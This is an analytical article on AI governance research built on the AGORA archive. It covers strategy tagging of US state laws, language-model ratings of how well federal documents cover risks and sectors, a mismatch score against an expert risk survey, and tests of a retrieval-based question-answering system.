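The Emerging Technology Observatory has since applied the strategy tags to Utah, where governance development and disclosure were common across four laws. Three of these are the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, passed in 2024, and two 2025 laws that amended it. The fourth sets rules for mental health chatbots. A count by law therefore treats one Utah policy as three, although it counts the NDAA's many provisions as a single law.

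ETO left a fifth law, Senate Bill 271, out of the table because it had no strategy tags at the time. Yet the law restricts unauthorised AI-generated impersonations of people. Annotators may have missed a tag, or the scheme may lack one for a simple ban. If it lacks one, counts of strategies will understate how often legislators prohibit things outright. That would matter a good deal for California, where several untagged laws restrict deceptive or explicit content.

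The Emerging Technology Observatory's next post on the states, *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2*, compared the texts of two laws instead of counting tags. Utah and Texas both run "regulatory sandboxes", programmes that let companies test AI systems under supervision while the state waives some of its rules. The post found that the two programmes share their main features but differ in the details. Utah lets a company stay for 12 months, with a possible 12-month extension, while Texas allows three years and may also grant an extension. Texas requires quarterly reports on the system's performance, and Utah requires companies to report incidents such as privacy breaches. These terms would matter to a company choosing between the two states, but presence-or-absence tags do not capture them.

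## What language models find when they read the archive

AGORA's tags record whether a document addresses a subject, but not how thoroughly. Since 2025 the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET have been building a second set of labels meant to measure this. A language model rates how fully each document covers the 24 risks in the MIT risk taxonomy and 14 sectors of the economy. According to CSET, the labels also cover the actors involved, a document's legal status, the stages of an AI system's life and the kinds of AI in scope.

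The risks in the taxonomy range from fraud to the welfare of AI systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) traces the taxonomy to a review by Peter Slattery and colleagues, who found that most of the 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks fitted into 24 types.

### The mapping project

In the October 2025 pilot, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents. CSET's summary of the pilot gives no figures for how often the models agreed with the reviewers. All six documents came from US jurisdictions, so the comparison did not test the models on AGORA's Chinese texts. It was also less than a third the size of the 2024 test of human tags, and some of the 24 risks may hardly have come up.

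The April 2026 update covers over 1,000 documents, from a copy of AGORA that the MIT AI Risk Initiative took on 23 March. It replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one. According to a third-party summary of MIT and CSET's update, the new scale is more reliable, and the team rewrote the model's instructions to make it less overconfident. The summary gives no figures for the improvement. Some of the gain in reliability would come simply from having fewer scores to choose from, because raters who used to pick neighbouring scores may now pick the same one.

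A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk or sector. A score of 2 means a brief mention with little or nothing on how to govern it. For a risk, a score of 3 requires explicit measures with clear procedures, typically at least a paragraph. For a sector, several dedicated sentences are usually enough for a 3.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to find coverage that isn't there when a document uses the language of governance, so it treats the scores as a guide to broad patterns, not as precise measurements. The clearest problem is with "governance failure", the risk that rules and oversight will not keep up with AI. A document that only sets up an oversight body should not count as covering this risk, but phrases such as "risk management" can lead the model to count it. The Initiative wrote on an earlier page that the model's understanding of the term was too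 poor to justify ranking governance failure among the most covered risks. The current page ranks it second and includes only the general warning.

Staff spot-check the classifications and adjust the instructions when they find mistakes. A systematic validation study is still under way.

### What 684 federal documents cover

Ho Ting Hung and colleagues used the April ratings in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, published in September 2026. They selected 684 US federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. These include bills that never passed, and a narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order.

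For each risk, Hung and colleagues measured breadth, the share of the 684 documents that mention it, and depth, the share of those documents that score a 3. Security vulnerabilities in AI systems have the greatest breadth, at 49% (332 documents), but only 73 of these documents discuss them in detail, a depth of 22%. Nine documents mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact and may collude or trigger one another's failures, and one of the nine discusses them in detail. No document mentions the welfare or rights of AI systems.

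No risk is discussed in detail by even half of the documents that mention it. Exposure to toxic content comes closest, at 45%, though that is only 17 of 38 documents. None of the 16 documents that mention the devaluation of human work and creativity discusses it in detail.

Low depth is partly to be expected in legislation. A bill that sets detailed rules for one risk and mentions four others in passing adds to the breadth of all five but covers only one in depth. Hung and colleagues suggest that brief treatment could be a deliberate choice to keep rules flexible or "symbolic governance", in which a text mentions a risk but includes nothing enforceable to address it. They accept that length and detail alone aren't enough to tell which it is.

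One of their main findings is that documents pay comparatively high attention to risks of governance, security and robustness (whether a system performs reliably). The model found governance failure in 267 documents and detailed treatment in 107 of them, more than for any other risk. But the governance finding is the least reliable of the three, because the MIT team found that the model over-counted in this category. The findings on security and robustness do not depend on the governance counts.

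Sector coverage is more uneven. National security appears in 415 documents and public administration in 392, each with a depth of about 68%. Healthcare appears in 170 and finance in 93, both with a depth just under 40%. National security leads partly because AGORA splits each NDAA into many documents.

### The expert survey

Hung and colleagues judged whether this distribution is sensible by comparing it with Saeri and colleagues' late 2025 survey of 272 AI experts from around the world. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. Experts rated only the risks in which they had expertise, and scored how vulnerable each of the 14 sectors is, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

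Information, finance and national security ranked as the most vulnerable sectors. Finance received a median of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it had no influence on the data or analysis.

The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would lead by 2030 to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming governments and organisations carry on as they are, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, it stayed above 10% for five. The table lists those five risks alongside Hung and colleagues' counts of federal documents.

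| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with countermeasures | Documents mentioning it | Documents treating it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 12% | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 12% | 112 | 48 |
| Environmental harm | 12% | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 11% | 21 | 1 |

The experts rated these five risks about equally likely to end in catastrophe, but federal documents mention each of the first two roughly three to six times as often as any of the others. Some of the difference may arise because environmental, labour and competition statutes apply to AI companies without naming AI. The estimates average the experts' personal beliefs. Saeri and colleagues caution that they are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definition of catastrophe could move a risk across the 10% line. An expert may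 have had in mind a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is a much lower threshold.

### How the mismatch score works

Hung and colleagues calculate a mismatch for every combination of a risk and a sector. They first convert the experts' median rating, v, to a scale from 0 to 1. They then subtract the sector's share, which is the proportion of documents on that risk that also mention the sector:

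mismatch = (v − 1) / 4 − share

Experts rated finance's vulnerability to fraud, scams and targeted manipulation at 5, which rescales to (5 − 1) / 4 = 1. Of the 160 documents that mention this risk, 20% also mention finance, so the mismatch is 1 − .20 = .80. A negative score would mean that the sector's share of documents exceeds its rescaled vulnerability rating.

Each sector has 24 of these scores, one for each risk. Hung and colleagues combine them with a root mean square, which means they square each score, average the squares and take the square root. This gives extra weight to large mismatches. A sector that scores .40 on every risk has a total of .40. A sector that scores .20 on half the risks and .60 on the other half has the same average score but a total of about .45.

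A second version of the score replaces the share with the square root of share × adjusted depth, so a sector gets little credit for many shallow mentions or a few detailed ones. Adjusted depth is 0.1 + 0.9 × depth. Without the 0.1, a sector would get no credit when every mention is brief.

Suppose that 30% of the documents that cover both fraud and finance do so in detail. Adjusted depth is then .1 + .9 × .30 = .37, the coverage value is √(.20 × .37) = .27, and the mismatch is .73. Adding depth lowers the mismatch, even though most of the documents are superficial, because .37 is higher than the original share of .20. If none of the documents gave detailed coverage, the mismatch would rise to .86. The two versions are therefore better compared by how they rank the sectors than by the size of their scores.

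Finance has the largest total when the score uses breadth alone. When it includes depth, finance and healthcare have the two largest.

### Does the mismatch reveal a gap?

The method produces a positive score for most combinations, so a positive score means less than it seems to. Experts rated most sectors 3 or higher, which converts to at least .50, but few sectors appear in half the documents on a given risk. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a share of 100% is not the target, since many documents rightly focus on one sector or one narrow problem.

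The rating can easily outweigh the coverage. For example, 44% of documents on false or misleading information mention national security. A sector with that share and a rating of 5 has a mismatch of .56, while a sector with a rating of 3 can't score above .50, even if no document mentions it. High totals for the sectors that experts worry about most are therefore partly a result of how the score is calculated.

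The fraud example also looks less alarming when compared with the full set of documents. Finance appears in 20% of the documents on fraud, compared with 14% of all 684. In the MIT taxonomy, fraud also includes plagiarism, impersonation and the creation of humiliating or sexual images, so a bill on fake sexual images lowers finance's share even though it has no reason to mention banks.

An appendix to the paper swaps the definition of fraud with the definition of cyberattacks and weapons. This is probably a mistake in the table, but if the model used the swapped definitions, the 160 "fraud" documents would be about cyberattacks and weapons.

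Squaring the scores also removes their minus signs, so a sector's total rises when it receives far more attention than its rating warrants, just as it does when the sector is neglected. The effect is probably small for finance, but it makes the totals for heavily covered sectors such as public administration harder to interpret.

Hung and colleagues ran two checks on the ranking. One removed AI welfare, which adds its full vulnerability rating to every sector's total because no document mentions it. Saeri and colleagues had left the AI welfare ratings out of their main results because experts struggled to interpret the question. This removal changed little, and finance kept the largest breadth-only mismatch. The other check lowered the .1 in adjusted depth to .05. Healthcare then swapped places with national security and dropped out of the top two, so its position depends on a fairly arbitrary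 number.

The most serious objection is that banks and hospitals already operate under extensive general law, which AGORA excludes. The experts' ratings don't resolve this, because Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as exposure and sensitivity to a risk, without separately accounting for existing legal protection. The language model may also miss some relevant AI documents. According to the third-party summary of the April update, the model relies heavily on explicit sector terms, so it could miss finance in a bill on automated credit decisions that doesn't use them.

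Hung and colleagues reply that the scores rank sectors by the mismatch between expert concern and attention in federal documents, and do not demonstrate that regulation is absent or failing. That fairly describes what the method can do, but their discussion sometimes goes further, as when they write that some sectors lack "regulatory attention commensurate with their rated vulnerability". They also argue that AI may create problems in finance and medicine that general rules don't fully address, such as decisions nobody can explain. They may well be right, but testing this would require reading the banking and medical rules.

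They are also concerned about delay, and note that several enacted provisions took more than a year to pass. The slowest, which took 664 days, concerns fellowships at the National Weather Service for which AI is a possible research topic, so it is poor evidence that urgent safeguards arrive late.

### Answering questions from the archive

Saahil Mathur and colleagues at Purdue University tried a different use of language models, answering users' questions from AGORA's text. In their system, described in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (published in March 2026), a search program called the retriever finds the 20 segments that seem most relevant to a question. A language model then writes an answer from those segments. Such systems are meant to reduce made-up information by basing answers on real documents.

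The team trained both parts for AI policy. They trained the retriever on examples of relevant and irrelevant segments. The answering model was Mistral 7B, a small model that runs on modest hardware, and they trained it on people's choices between pairs of answers to 2,000 questions. They tested the combinations on 300 questions drawn from articles on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's blog. They also tested GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, without web search.

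| Retriever | Answering model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard Mistral | .581 |
| Standard | Standard Mistral | .605 |
| Trained | Standard Mistral | .580 |
| Standard | Trained Mistral | .601 |
| Trained | Trained Mistral | .559 |
| None | GPT-5.4 | .777 |

Access to AGORA improved Mistral's accuracy by about two percentage points, but the gain disappeared when the trained retriever was used. With 300 questions, differences this small could be due to chance. The results give no evidence that training improved the answers, though they do not prove that it made them worse.

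Yet by some measures the trained retriever was clearly better at searching. One common measure is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant segment, averaged over all questions. The standard retriever scored .64 and the best trained version .75, so relevant text tended to appear nearer the top of the trained version's results.

However, the answering model receives all 20 segments, and the trained versions' top 20 contained only 48% to 51% of the segments marked as relevant, compared with 59% for the standard retriever. The trained versions may have moved one good segment up the list while losing others that the answer needed. This comparison somewhat favours the standard retriever, because the team looked for relevant segments only among that retriever's results.

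Mathur and colleagues emphasize gaps in the archive more. One question was which section of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 provides for AI research institutes. Their copy of AGORA lacked that act, so the retriever returned similar provisions from earlier years, and the untrained answering model sometimes presented them as the 2026 law. AGORA has since added provisions from the act. Another question was about the public sector's role in AI adoption in South Korea. The retriever found texts from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, and the system described their contents as South Korean policy. When the right document is missing, a better search for similar wording does not help and can make the wrong document look more convincing.

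An answer can follow an Australian document closely and still be wrong about South Korea. The usual check for invented claims may not catch this error, because it measures "faithfulness", the proportion of claims in an answer that the supplied text supports. The trained Mistral scored .80 on this measure and the standard version scored .78.

GPT-5.4 scored 17 points higher than the best Mistral system, which suggests that the choice of model mattered more than the training. Part of this lead may come from the test, since some questions concerned policies missing from AGORA and the blog articles may have been in GPT-5.4's training data. The team did not test GPT-5.4 with AGORA's segments, so the results don't show how much the archive would help a stronger model.

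Policy researchers who reviewed some of the Mistral system's answers found that it generally identified the main themes and cited relevant segments, but was weaker on legal detail. One answer stated that Turkey's national AI strategy and the EU's AI Act both sort AI systems by risk level, but also stated that the Turkish strategy does not explicitly mention such an approach. The reviewer confirmed that the second statement was correct.
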